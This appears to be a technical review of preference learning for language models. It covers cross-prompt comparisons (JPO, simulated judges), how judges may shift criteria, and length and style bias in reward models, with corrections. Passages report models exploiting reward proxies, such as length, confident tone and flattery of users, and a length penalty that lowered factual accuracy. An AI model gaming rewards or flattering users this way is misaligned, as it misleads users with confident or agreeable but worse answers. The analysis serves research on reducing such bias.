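The 40-word gift summary is the clearest case in which length might have mattered. It lost to a 22-word summary of the same post that the judge found easier to read, but won against a 17-word summary of a different post because it gave a fuller picture. The judge may have been responding to length, or to the feelings that the extra words described. In the four pairs with full texts, the longer answer won twice and the shorter one won twice. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate how preferences can change, so they don't indicate what usually happens.

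The fireplace answer suggests that judges may not always have checked what they called correct. According to that answer, burning paper in an ordinary fireplace is definitely unsafe because the fire burns slowly and smokes. The explanation is muddled, but it reads like a considered reply, and the judge praised it as correct.

The instructions make all of these reasons harder to interpret. People read questions asking whether each response was helpful, naturally worded and factually accurate. The instructions given to ChatGPT listed accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. Each list was essentially the same for same-prompt and cross-prompt comparisons. A person who gave accuracy as a reason may have been repeating the instructions, and asking about natural language openly encouraged people to reward fluency.

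Unlike Johnson's students, these judges started with general criteria, as did the people whom Bettman and Sujan primed. This may have made their choices easier, but it would also have hidden much of any shift from specific criteria to abstract ones. The study did not measure such a shift anyway. Nobody rated how abstract the explanations were, and the researchers did not test whether length or fluency influenced choices more when the prompts differed than when they were the same. The data are public, so others could still test this for length.

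### Training a model on the choices

The researchers then used cross-prompt comparisons to train a language model. Their baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO does need two answers to the same prompt, so they extended it into a method that they call joint preference optimization (JPO). It in effect gives each prompt x and answer y this score:

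score(x, y) = β log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)] + β log [p(x) / p₀(x)]

Here p is a probability under the model in training, and p₀ is the same probability under the starting model. Training raises the score of the preferred prompt-and-answer pair relative to the other pair. The first term is the score that DPO uses, and it grows as the model becomes more likely to give that answer to that prompt. The second term depends only on the prompt, so it is a prompt offset. When both answers have the same prompt, the second term cancels and JPO is identical to DPO.

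As with a reward model, the effect of a bias depends on which term it ends up in during training. A preference for longer answers in the first term would make the model write longer answers. A bias in the second term would only make some questions more probable, which matters little in a chatbot that only has to answer them.

Bansal and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a fairly small open model, on ChatGPT's choices rather than on the 2,000 human comparisons. To test the results, they had each model answer 500 new prompts, and ChatGPT compared each answer with one that people had preferred in the original datasets. The win rate is the percentage of prompts on which ChatGPT chose the model's answer.

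| Training | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 43.8 | 57.4 |
| DPO on same-prompt comparisons | 67.7 | 71.7 |
| KTO, which doesn't need paired answers | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| JPO on cross-prompt comparisons only | 71.7 | 69 |
| JPO on both kinds | 72.9 | 75.0 |

JPO with both kinds of comparison beat DPO by 5.2 points on summaries and 3.3 on dialogue, and it did better in each of the three training runs. Its lead over KTO on summaries was only 1.5 points, which is small given that DPO's results ranged from 64.8 to 69.4 between runs.

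JPO had about twice as much preference data as DPO in the main experiment, which could have explained the gain. The researchers therefore trained another model on an equal mixture of the two kinds of comparison, with the same total number as DPO. On summaries this model scored 71.9, still 4.2 points ahead of DPO, so the advantage on that task came from something other than the amount of data.

Cross-prompt comparisons alone did better than DPO on summaries but worse on dialogue. The dialogue figure of 69 per cent appears in the first version of the paper, while the published version gives only the result for summaries. This could mean that cross-prompt comparisons become less useful as the tasks become less alike, but the two datasets differ in many other ways, so the results can't establish that.

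### ChatGPT as teacher and examiner

ChatGPT both labelled the training data and judged the trained models. If its choices were biased towards long answers, the models would have learned to write long answers and then scored higher for doing so. DPO was also trained on ChatGPT's labels, so a bias that was equally strong in both kinds of comparison would not automatically give JPO an advantage.

But suppose that ChatGPT gave extra weight to length when the prompts differed. The model trained with JPO would then have learned a stronger preference for length than the one trained with DPO, and would have written longer answers to the 500 test prompts. An examiner that also favored longer answers would have given it a higher win rate. Better answers would also have raised the win rate, so the gains of 5.2 and 3.3 points don't show whether the hypothesis about shallow proxies is true. The researchers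 do not report how long the models' answers were.

Human judges would have been a useful check here, because ChatGPT often disagreed with people. For cross-prompt summaries, it agreed with human labels only 60 per cent of the time, while guessing would have agreed at least 50 per cent of the time. JPO's advantage over DPO was also largest on summaries.

The researchers also compared JPO with DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with a broad set of instructions. JPO's length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for differences in answer length, was 1.8 points higher than DPO's. This adjustment makes it harder to attribute the gain to answer length.

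However, nobody judged the cross-prompt pairs used in this test, so no judge could have given length too much weight when comparing them. To save effort, the researchers took a public set of 60,000 same-prompt comparisons, paired an answer that had won on one prompt with an answer that had lost on another, and treated the earlier winner as the preferred answer. Their own judges had agreed with that assumption in only 52 per cent of mixed pairs. The 1.8 points show that JPO can benefit from cross-prompt pairs constructed this way, but they don't show what happens when people or models judge such pairs themselves.

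### How far the tasks differed

Bansal and colleagues warn that comparing answers to different instructions may be difficult when the instructions are very dissimilar. They give the example of a request for a fried rice recipe and a request for help in stealing a neighbour's wifi. The first calls for a helpful answer and the second for a harmful one, and they expect judges to be biased towards one kind or the other. They suggest measuring how similar instructions are to decide which pairs to compare.

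That suggestion would exclude most cross-task comparisons, but all the summaries in the study came from one task. A judge could therefore apply the same specific criteria to both summaries, such as whether each included the main event or got the writer's question right. A judge comparing summaries of two different posts might need to read more, but wouldn't need new criteria. In Johnson's terms, this is closer to choosing between two televisions than between a television and a refrigerator.

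The dialogue pairs were more varied. A question about a dog has little in common with a request for chili recipes, but both users wanted short, practical help. Judges could look for a direct answer to each, and the choice was easy when one answer was evasive or made no sense. They would have much less basis for choosing between a working computer program and a good poem.

The study also didn't measure how different the tasks in each pair were, so it can't show whether agreement or the weight people gave to length changed as the tasks became less alike. Johnson had three levels of similarity, but this study had only two formats, same prompt and different prompts. Agreement fell less in the more varied collection. If people think more abstractly or rely more on length only when the tasks are very different, this design would have missed it.

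## Simulated cross-prompt comparisons, and what changes if judges shift criteria

Bansal and colleagues could not separate better labels from biased ones, because ChatGPT both labelled the training data and graded the results. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating the judge. They assigned every answer a true score, so they could control how many labels were wrong. Their work makes the strongest case for cross-prompt comparisons, but their simulated judge used the same criteria in every comparison.

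### Why labels could be more accurate across prompts

A judge is more likely to pick the better of two answers when one is much better than the other. Sun and colleagues express this as

P(correct label) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap))

The gap is the difference in true quality, and β, the judge's acuity, is how sharply accuracy rises as the gap widens. A judge with a β of 0 is guessing. A judge with a β of 1 is right 62 per cent of the time when the gap is 0.5 and 88 per cent when it is 2.

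Developers can't easily make their judges better at telling answers apart, but they can choose pairs of answers that differ more in quality. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the quality of answers to one prompt follows a normal distribution with variance σ². They report that 67.5 per cent of labels are correct when β²σ² is 1, and 72.5 per cent when it is 2.

Both figures should be higher by the paper's own derivation, at 72.5 and 77.8 per cent, because the difference between two independent answers has a variance of 2σ², not σ². This error doesn't affect the argument, because accuracy depends only on the judge's acuity multiplied by the spread of quality. Doubling either one has the same effect on accuracy.

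Two answers to different prompts usually differ more in quality than two answers to the same prompt, because some prompts get better answers than others. Sun and colleagues prove that cross-prompt labels are therefore at least as accurate on average as same-prompt labels, provided two conditions hold. The distribution of answer quality must have the same symmetric, single-peaked shape for every prompt, though its centre and width can vary. The judge's accuracy must also rise with the quality gap between the two answers, but by less and less as the gap grows.

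The proof combines two effects. When average quality differs between two prompts, the typical gap between their answers moves away from zero. When the spread of quality differs, the cross-prompt gap also varies slightly more than same-prompt gaps do on average. For example, if quality has a standard deviation of 1 on one prompt and 3 on another, the same-prompt differences have standard deviations of 1.4 and 4.2, which average 2.8, while the cross-prompt difference has a standard deviation of 3.2. The proof also assumes that the difference in quality between two answers has the same shape of distribution as the quality of a single answer. This holds for normal distributions but not for every distribution the theorem covers, so the normal case is the safest to rely on.

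The theorem assumes, without testing it, that judges see a quality gap equally well whether or not the prompts match.

More accurate labels are not always more useful. Suppose summaries are nearly always good and poems nearly always bad. A judge comparing a summary with a poem will usually be right, but the label mostly reflects which prompt gets better answers. The label helps a model rank two poems only if the features that separate summaries from poems also separate good poems from bad ones.

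### What the simulations found

For the experiments, Sun and colleagues used three open language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B) and a fine-tuned version of each. The prompts came from two Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, with about 42,000 training prompts in each. Every model wrote ten answers to each training prompt.

Sun and colleagues then scored the answers with an existing open reward model, which they call "golden" because they treated its scores as the truth. They added errors using the accuracy formula, so close pairs received more wrong labels than clear ones. Across the values of β they tried, between 5 and 38 per cent of labels were wrong.

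They trained small reward models on between 5,000 and 40,000 of these labels. They tested each reward model by having it pick the best of 500 answers to each new prompt, then checking how highly the golden model scored its choice. They did over 12,000 runs across the six language models and two datasets, varying the noise level, number of labels, way of pairing answers and type of reward model, and repeating each setting five times.

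In the main comparison, with 40,000 labels and a β of 1, cross-prompt labels produced better reward models than same-prompt labels. The models were tested only on choosing among answers to the same prompt, where prompt offsets cancel. They must therefore have learned something from the cross-prompt labels about what makes one answer better than another.

Sun and colleagues then varied how much the answers to a prompt differed. When they paired the two middle-ranked of the ten answers to each prompt, same-prompt labels often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt labels helped a great deal. When they paired the best answer with the worst, cross-prompt labels offered little benefit but did no obvious harm.

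Developers couldn't choose pairs this way in practice, because they would already need a good reward model to rank the ten answers. But the average gap between two randomly chosen answers was close to the gap between the two middle-ranked ones. Ordinary same-prompt data may therefore contain many pairs that are too similar to improve a reward model much.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, extended this work to active learning, in which the current reward model helps choose which pairs to label next. They compared eight ways of choosing pairs, using three language models and the same two datasets. Cross-prompt pairs improved the results in most cases. Allowing them also provides far more pairs to choose from, since ten answers to each of 500 prompts give 22,500 same-prompt pairs and millions of cross-prompt ones.

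Shen and colleagues also explain why the easiest pairs aren't the best ones to label. The information in a comparison depends on the square of the difference between the two answers' features, multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first answer wins. They compare a pair that is too easy to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

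If quality were the only feature and β were 1, a quality gap of 1 would give 0.20 units of information, a gap of 2.4 would give 0.44, and a gap of 5 would give 0.17. Information would peak at a gap of about 2.4, where the judge would be right about 92 per cent of the time. Most of the average accuracies above are well below that, so widening the gaps would usually give more information, up to that peak.

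Cross-prompt comparisons helped most with entropy sampling, which picks the pairs whose winner the current reward model predicts with the least confidence. If the judges are human, a shift in criteria could also do the most harm in these pairs. For example, when a summary and a recipe are almost equally good, a slightly stronger preference for length can decide the choice.

Neither set of simulations could detect such a shift. The golden reward model scored each answer separately, and the added errors depended only on the gap between the scores, so length could not count for more when the prompts differed. The simulations show that cross-prompt labels can help when judges have fixed criteria, but people's criteria may not be fixed.

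The golden model's scores may also exaggerate how much quality differs between prompts. If it learned from same-prompt comparisons, as most reward models do, its training data didn't determine its prompt offsets, so part of the extra spread across prompts could be arbitrary. A simulated judge would label cross-prompt pairs accurately by the golden model's standard, but people might not see the same gaps in quality.

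The main assumption is that every prompt-and-answer pair has a single value and that people base their choices on it. If this holds, Shen and colleagues argue, answers to different prompts can be compared. Changing one word of a prompt without changing its meaning probably leaves the same answers helpful or harmful, so such pairs remain comparable. A request for a summary and a request for a recipe differ far more. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the value might change too abruptly between prompts for a model to carry over what it has learned.

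### Contrasting answers that nobody has compared

Developers can also use cross-prompt pairs without collecting new judgements. In *Relative Preference Optimization*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) started with ordinary same-prompt comparisons and contrasted each winning answer with the losing answers to both its own prompt and other prompts. Eight prompts then provide 64 contrasts instead of the usual eight.

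In an example from Yin and colleagues, one prompt is a request to explain photosynthesis and another is a request to describe why sunlight is important for plants. Their method treats a rejected answer about sunlight as worse than the preferred answer about photosynthesis. This is reasonable when the prompts are similar, but less so when one is a request for a poem. They therefore also tried giving more weight to pairs with similar prompts, using a separate model to measure the similarity.

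They trained Mistral-7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and GPT-4 compared its answers with the preferred answers in the dataset:

| How the training weighted the pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Same-prompt pairs only (direct preference optimization) | 72.3% |
| All pairs equally | 68.4% |
| 80% of the weight on same-prompt pairs, the rest spread evenly | 69.9% |
| By prompt similarity, after splitting up the original pairs | 75.0% |
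| By prompt similarity, with the original pairs kept | 78.5% |

Yin and colleagues conclude that only related prompts make good contrasts, and their evidence is suggestive. All five win rates match whole numbers of wins out of 256, so there were probably 256 test prompts. The drop from 72.3 to 68.4 per cent would then be a difference of ten answers, which could be chance. The difference between weighting all pairs equally and weighting them by similarity, with the original pairs kept, is more convincing, at 26 answers. On summaries, the same method beat direct preference optimization by only 1.2 points.

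Nobody judged the cross-prompt pairs, so these results don't show that people judge dissimilar answers badly. The method assumes that a winner on one prompt is better than a loser on another. Bansal and colleagues' judges agreed with that assumption in only about half of such pairs, so many of the contrasts in the equal-weight version may have been wrong. Giving less weight to dissimilar prompts could help by reducing the effect of wrong contrasts, even if real judgements of the same pairs would have been useful.

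### If cross-prompt comparisons are harder

The simplest way to relax Sun and colleagues' assumption is to let the judge's acuity fall when the prompts differ. Suppose answer quality has variance σ² within each prompt, and the prompts' average quality also has variance σ². The difference in quality between two answers then has variance 2σ² if they share a prompt and 4σ² if they don't, so the typical gap is √2 times as large across prompts.

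Because accuracy depends on acuity multiplied by spread, the advantage disappears if acuity falls from β to β/√2, or about 71 per cent of its former level. Below that, same-prompt labels are more accurate. With β²σ² equal to 1, the figures are:

| Comparison | Judge's acuity | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt | β | 72.5% |
| Different prompts | β | 77.8% |
| Different prompts | 0.71β | 72.5% |
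| Different prompts | 0.5β | 67.5% |

The break-even point depends on how much the prompts differ in average quality. If the variance of those averages is k times σ², cross-prompt labels lose their advantage when acuity falls to β/√(1 + k). When k is 3, acuity can fall by half before same-prompt labels are better. When k is 0 and every prompt has the same spread in quality, any fall in acuity makes cross-prompt labels worse than same-prompt ones.

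Economists already have models in which error grows with dissimilarity. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, study a family of them in which

P(A preferred to B) = F((u(A) − u(B)) / d(A, B))

Here u is the value of an option, d is the distance between the two options, and F is an increasing function that turns the ratio into a probability. A greater distance moves the choice probabilities closer to 50–50 without changing which option is better. Bradley-Terry is the special case where the distance is the same for every pair and F is the logistic curve.

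One member of the family, the nested logit model, sorts options into groups. The distance between two options is at most 1 if they are in the same group and exactly 1 if they are in different groups. If each prompt is a group with an internal distance of 0.5, an answer that is better by 1 has an 88 per cent chance of beating another answer to the same prompt, but only a 73 per cent chance of beating an answer to a different prompt.

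He and Natenzon illustrate the idea with a child who can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. Adding a bell makes the bicycle slightly better, so the child immediately picks it over the plain one, but still can't decide between it and the pony. A Bradley-Terry model can't represent this. If the child picks the bicycle with the bell over the plain one 95 per cent of the time, and picks the plain bicycle and the pony equally often, the model must predict that the bicycle with the bell also beats the pony 95 per cent of the time.

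A 1969 experiment by Tversky and Russo gives a rough idea of how large the effect can be. They asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles had the larger area. For the same difference in area, the inmates were right 85 per cent of the time when the shapes were similar and 67 per cent when they were less alike.

Under the logistic formula, that means acuity falls to about 41 per cent, well below the break-even level of 71 per cent. If texts behaved like these rectangles, the prompts' average quality would have to vary about five times as much as quality within a prompt for cross-prompt labels to be as accurate as within-prompt ones. Texts may behave quite differently, since a judge can read them closely and the quality of writing is nothing like area.

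Shubatt and Yang report in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* that people made errors more than four times as often when the ratio of value difference to dissimilarity was lowest as when it was highest. They were choosing between goods whose values the experimenters had assigned. The closest evidence for texts comes from Bansal and colleagues, whose judges agreed less often when comparing summaries from different prompts than when comparing summaries from the same prompt. If the judges' acuity had stayed the same and quality had varied more across prompts, they should have agreed more often.

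In these models, the judge still picks the better of two options more than half the time. Shubatt and Yang describe two-option choices in their model as noisy but unbiased, so a developer could offset these errors by collecting more labels.

### If judges change their criteria

A criterion shift has to be modelled differently because it changes the judge's weights. Suppose a judge compares two texts by multiplying their difference on each feature by a weight and adding the results. For feature k, the weight is a when the texts share a prompt and b when they don't. The reward model has to fit both kinds of comparison with a single weight, v, for that feature.

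The reward model can't use separate weights because it scores one prompt and answer at a time, without information about what the judge compared them with. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) analyses this kind of problem, in which judgements depend on context hidden from the model. It proves that ordinary preference training then ranks options by a version of the Borda count (roughly, how often each would beat a randomly chosen alternative) instead of by their average value.

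When the differences in score are small, the result is close to an average. Training finds the best-fitting weights when, for each feature, the difference between the judges' choice probabilities and the model's, multiplied by the feature difference, averages zero. The Bradley-Terry curve is nearly straight around 50 per cent, where a difference of t in score gives a probability of about ½ + t/4. If the feature differences average zero and are uncorrelated with each other, the condition for each feature becomes

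(1 − q) × S × (a − v) + q × C × (b − v) = 0

where q is the share of comparisons that are cross-prompt, and S and C are the variances of the feature difference in same-prompt and cross-prompt pairs. Solving for v gives

v = [(1 − q) × S × a + q × C × b] / [(1 − q) × S + q × C]

Each fitted weight is therefore an average of the judge's two weights, and it is closer to the one the judge uses in the kind of comparison where the feature varies more. This follows from Shen and colleagues' point about information. A pair of texts with very different lengths reveals more about how much the judge values length than a pair with similar lengths.

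For example, suppose a judge gives length a weight of 0.2 in same-prompt comparisons and 0.6 in cross-prompt ones. Length differences have a variance of 0.2 in same-prompt pairs and 1.0 in cross-prompt ones, because different tasks call for texts of different lengths. With equal numbers of each kind, the fitted weight on length is (0.2 × 0.2 + 1.0 × 0.6) / 1.2, or about 0.53. The judge's weight on quality falls from 1.0 in same-prompt comparisons to 0.5 in cross-prompt ones. If quality varies equally in both kinds, the fitted weight on quality is 0.75.

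The invented numbers also show that a small share of cross-prompt comparisons can have a large effect:

| Share of cross-prompt comparisons | Weight on length | Weight on quality | Length weight ÷ quality weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| All | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.20 |

When only one comparison in ten is cross-prompt, length's weight relative to quality rises by about 80 per cent. When half are cross-prompt, the reward model can reverse the judge's same-prompt preferences. Suppose one of two answers to a prompt is better by 0.4 but shorter by 0.9. Under the same-prompt weights, the better answer gains 0.40 for quality and loses 0.18 for length, so it leads by 0.22. Under the fitted weights, it gains 0.30 and loses 0.48, so it trails by 0.18.

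More noise alone would have the opposite effect here. If cross-prompt comparisons halved both of the judge's weights, to 0.1 for length and 0.5 for quality, the fitted weights in an equal mixture would be 0.12 and 0.75. Length would count for less relative to quality than in the same-prompt data, because more of the evidence about length comes from the noisier comparisons. So lower agreement between judges is not by itself a sign that a reward model will learn to favour length.

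The formula is least reliable when score differences are large. The Bradley-Terry curve flattens as choices become one-sided, so pairs with very large differences influence the fit less than the formula implies. Averaging length and quality separately is also inaccurate if longer answers tend to be better, because the reward model can then partly substitute one for the other.

### What prompt offsets can absorb

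The calculation also leaves out the prompt, which the reward model receives as input. If judges prefer longer answers when comparing across prompts, the reward model could fit part of that preference by raising the offsets of prompts that call for long answers, such as requests for recipes, without changing how it ranks two recipes.

How much of the bias an offset can absorb depends on what the judges respond to. In the example, length differences have a variance of 0.2 between answers to the same prompt and 1.0 between answers to different prompts. If answers vary around their prompt's typical length by the same amount in both cases, the other 0.8 comes from differences in typical length between prompts. An offset can absorb that part because it is predictable from the prompts.

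It can't predict whether a particular recipe is longer than most recipes. If judges respond to the actual number of words, they still give that remaining variation a weight of 0.6 in cross-prompt comparisons. Its variance is 0.2 in both kinds of comparison, so with equal numbers of each, the fitted weight is 0.4, halfway between 0.2 and 0.6.

| What the reward model can do | Fitted weight on length |
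|---|---|
| It has no prompt offsets | 0.53 |
| It has offsets, and judges respond to each text's actual length | 0.40 |
| It has offsets, and the extra taste is only for the length typical of the task | 0.20 |

In the last case, judges might favor a recipe because recipes in general are detailed, but pay no extra attention to how long this one is. The offsets then absorb the whole criterion shift, and the reward model ranks answers to the same prompt as if the weight on length had not increased. But if judges respond to the actual length, half of the increase in that weight from 0.2 to 0.6 remains even with ideal offsets.

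If each prompt appeared in only one cross-prompt comparison, a very flexible reward model could in principle memorise a separate offset for every prompt and fit the judges' choices perfectly. It would then learn nothing from those choices about how to rank answers to the same prompt.

Sun and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't what usually happens. Their reward models trained on cross-prompt labels ranked 500 answers to a single prompt better than models trained on same-prompt labels, so some of what they learned must have been about features of the answers. If reward models can learn features of real quality from cross-prompt labels and use them in same-prompt rankings, they can probably do the same with length. However, these were small networks working from fixed numerical summaries of each text, and a large reward model might divide a bias between offsets and features differently.

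Training may also favour a general rule about length, since *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* argues that Bradley-Terry reward models tend to pick up surface-level correlations. But the kind of task is usually obvious from the prompt, so an adjustment for recipes should be easy to learn. When a preference for length appears only in cross-prompt choices, no known experiment measures how much of it the model learns as a general rule and how much as an adjustment for particular kinds of task.

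Some training methods allow less absorption. Bansal and colleagues' method includes a prompt offset, but Yin and colleagues' method assumes that the corresponding term is the same for every prompt. The latter scores an answer by how much more likely the language model has become to write it. Because the probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt must add up to one, the model can't raise the score of every recipe at once. To fit a preference for recipes, it has to make some recipes more likely and others less likely, which changes what it writes.

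Even complete absorption would protect only the rankings within a prompt. Selection from a mixed pool would still favour prompts that call for long texts, and a test that compares answers to one prompt at a time would miss this. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measure how much reward scores vary between and within prompts, then compare this with the variation in human ratings. This could reveal offsets that spread the prompts too far apart. But if the human ratings also favoured tasks with long answers, the reward scores could match them and still be wrong.

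## Length and style bias in reward models trained on same-prompt comparisons

Reward models tend to favour long answers even when developers train them only on same-prompt comparisons. Cross-task comparisons would therefore strengthen or weaken an existing bias. To measure this effect, researchers need to know how strong the bias already is and how well the usual corrections work.

### How much of a score comes from length

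Biased comparisons can lead a reward model to ignore quality and favour longer answers, according to *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which cites a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues. Part of the bias arises because developers ask judges to choose the more informative answer, which is usually longer. The data record only which answer won, so a reward model can fit the same choices by rewarding either information or length.

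Lamparth and colleagues measured length bias in five reward models, using answers to AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. The correlation between score and length had an average magnitude of 0.316. A correlation of that size means that length accounts for about 10 per cent of the variation in scores.

That figure pools answers to all the prompts, so it mixes two relationships. Prompts that call for long answers may have higher offsets, so their answers score higher on average. Longer answers may also score higher than shorter answers to the same prompt, and in theory only this second relationship affects what a trained model writes.

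The difference matters when developers try to correct the bias. One published method fits a smooth curve relating score to length and subtracts it from the scores. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it, the average size of the pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but length bias remained among answers to the same prompt. On AlpacaEval, the four strongest reward models now gave lower scores to longer answers to the same prompt, and in three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer answers to the same problem after the correction, and the four strongest did so more than before.

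Differences between prompts could explain both results. Suppose an extra 100 words raises the score by 0.2 points among answers to the same prompt. Suppose also that when one prompt's answers average 100 words longer than another's, their average score is 0.6 points higher, and that 80 per cent of the variance in length lies between prompts. The pooled slope is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.52 points per 100 words. After a developer subtracts that slope, a recipe that is 100 words longer than another answer to the same prompt scores 0.32 points lower, instead of 0.2 points higher.

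The opposite can happen in mathematics, where harder problems need longer solutions and may get lower scores. The pooled slope could then be negative, and subtracting it would add a bonus for length. A developer who corrected a reward model trained on cross-task comparisons would face the same difficulty, because those comparisons affect both the offsets and the weight on length.

Lamparth and colleagues also used corrected scores to pick the best of several answers. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell below its original level in two of the combinations they tested and rose in two others. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 percentage points in one combination.

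### Penalising length during training

Developers can also subtract a penalty for length while they train the language model. Lamparth and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and a reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They used GRPO, a training method that draws several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The language model received

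reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

A token is a word or part of a word, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers tried λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each.

| Result after training | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of an answer | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well that confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
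| Accuracy on TriviaQA, which has open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because the pressure to exploit one feature moves to another. Cautious phrases add length, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. A simpler cause of some of the lost accuracy could be that a model forced to answer briefly has less room to recall relevant facts before giving its answer.

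Length is also linked to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users or flattering them. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for prompt and model. A penalty on length could therefore reward flattery. In the training experiment, however, sycophancy showed no statistically significant change, so training pressure on one feature does not necessarily affect another linked to it.

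One style bias can replace another, which complicates any test of cross-task comparisons. Judges might give more weight to a confident tone or neat headings when comparing unlike texts, and a researcher who recorded only length would miss this. A developer who noticed longer answers and added a length penalty might also introduce a different bias without restoring the original model's behavior.

### Why a test on existing answers can miss the problem

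Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or one that overcorrects and lowers quality. This holds even if the checker knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test answers the same and changes only the language model that training starts from, so all the test results are identical. But the four starting models tend to write different kinds of answers, so training on the same corrected reward changes them differently. One improves without gaining a new bias, another improves but gains one, and the other two fail in different ways.

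Researchers can test a correction by using the corrected reward model to train a model or to choose the best of many answers, and then examining the output. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two starting models, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to confirm a successful correction. Quality fell in at least one setting for five of the works, although the evidence for two of these came from Lamparth and colleagues' own retests. Another 12 reported better output after optimisation but did not fully track other biases, and the remaining 13 did not measure how optimisation changed quality.

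### When length is a fair sign of quality

If more detailed answers are better, and detail makes them longer, a good reward model will score longer answers higher on average. A correction that removes this relationship can also remove some of the credit the model rightly gives for detail. Lamparth and colleagues give this as one cause of overcorrection, and note that rescaling the correction generally won't fix it.

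Li and colleagues' method illustrates the trade-off by training the reward model to predict the judges' choices while making its predictions as uninformative as possible about an unwanted feature, such as length. A second network is trained to predict that feature from the reward model's internal representation of the two answers, and the training discourages representations that make this easy. They measure dependence on the feature with mutual information, which covers any kind of statistical dependence, including curved relationships that a correlation can miss. If judges preferred medium-length answers to both very short and very long ones, for example, the correlation between length and preference could be close to zero.

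Li and colleagues tested the method on length, formatting and sycophancy. They report that it consistently did better than earlier corrections, and that the language models trained with it also did better on a range of benchmarks.

But even a perfect reward model would not fully satisfy this objective. Suppose the better answer is also the longer one in 70 per cent of pairs. If a reward model always chose the better answer without considering length, its choices would still carry 0.12 bits of information, out of a possible 1 bit, about which answer was longer. The objective penalises those 0.12 bits, and the developer has to decide how large the penalty should be.

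Researchers can separate length from quality by changing one while holding the other steady, for example by adding words to an answer without adding content and seeing whether its score rises. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, used controlled rewrites of this kind and found that their reward model was robust to longer answers and to answers that drifted slightly off topic.

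Lu and colleagues train a decoder to reconstruct the intent of the prompt from an answer alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the answer probably addresses the request. They use the size of the decoder's error when training the reward model, to encourage it to rely on how well an answer fits its prompt, rather than penalising length directly. Across mathematics, helpfulness and safety benchmarks, the decoder picked the shorter and less sycophantic candidate with 87.7 per cent accuracy. When they used the resulting reward model to choose the best of several answers, its choices were shorter and had higher length-controlled win rates.

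### The part of a score that ignores the prompt

A reward model can do well in training while making little use of the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, point out that a dataset rarely contains the same pair of answers twice. The reward model can therefore fit the judges' choices by learning what winning answers tend to look like, even if it never uses the prompt.

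Mao and colleagues tested this with the public reward model QRM-Llama3-8B and two of the datasets used to train it. They calculated the gap between the model's scores for the two answers in each pair, then replaced the prompt with others drawn at random from the same dataset and calculated the gap again. The new gaps still centred on the original values. One would expect much of the gap to disappear, since two answers about soup, for example, are both useless for a prompt about taxes.

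They then split the score into two parts:

r(x, y) = prompt-related reward(x, y) + prompt-free reward(y)

The prompt-free reward depends only on the answer, not the prompt. Unlike a prompt offset, it does not cancel when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so it affects their ranking.

To find the prompt-free gap between two answers, Mao and colleagues consider the prompts that could have produced both. They look for the single number that, when subtracted from the score gap on every one of those prompts, leaves each answer with an average probability of one-half of being preferred. Suppose that a long recipe and a short one could both answer three equally likely prompts:

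| Prompt | Gap in favour of the long recipe | Prompt-free part | Prompt-related part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the recipe to a beginner | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Give me a recipe | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Give me the recipe in brief | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Subtracting 1 leaves gaps of 1, 0 and −1, which correspond to probabilities of 73, 50 and 27 per cent, with an average of 50 per cent. The reward model raises the short recipe's score when the user wants a brief one, but it generally scores the long recipe higher by the same amount, so the two texts get equal scores.

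If cross-task comparisons made judges reward length, the effect on rankings would appear in the prompt-free part, because a judge who adds half a point per 100 words, whatever the user asked for, is using a criterion that depends only on the text. The same is true of a judge who rewards fluent sentences or tidy formatting.

An abstract criterion does not have to work this way. If judges in cross-task comparisons carefully considered which text does more of what its user asked for, their choices would add to the prompt-related part. Mao and colleagues' split therefore separates two effects that are easy to confuse when both are called "abstract".

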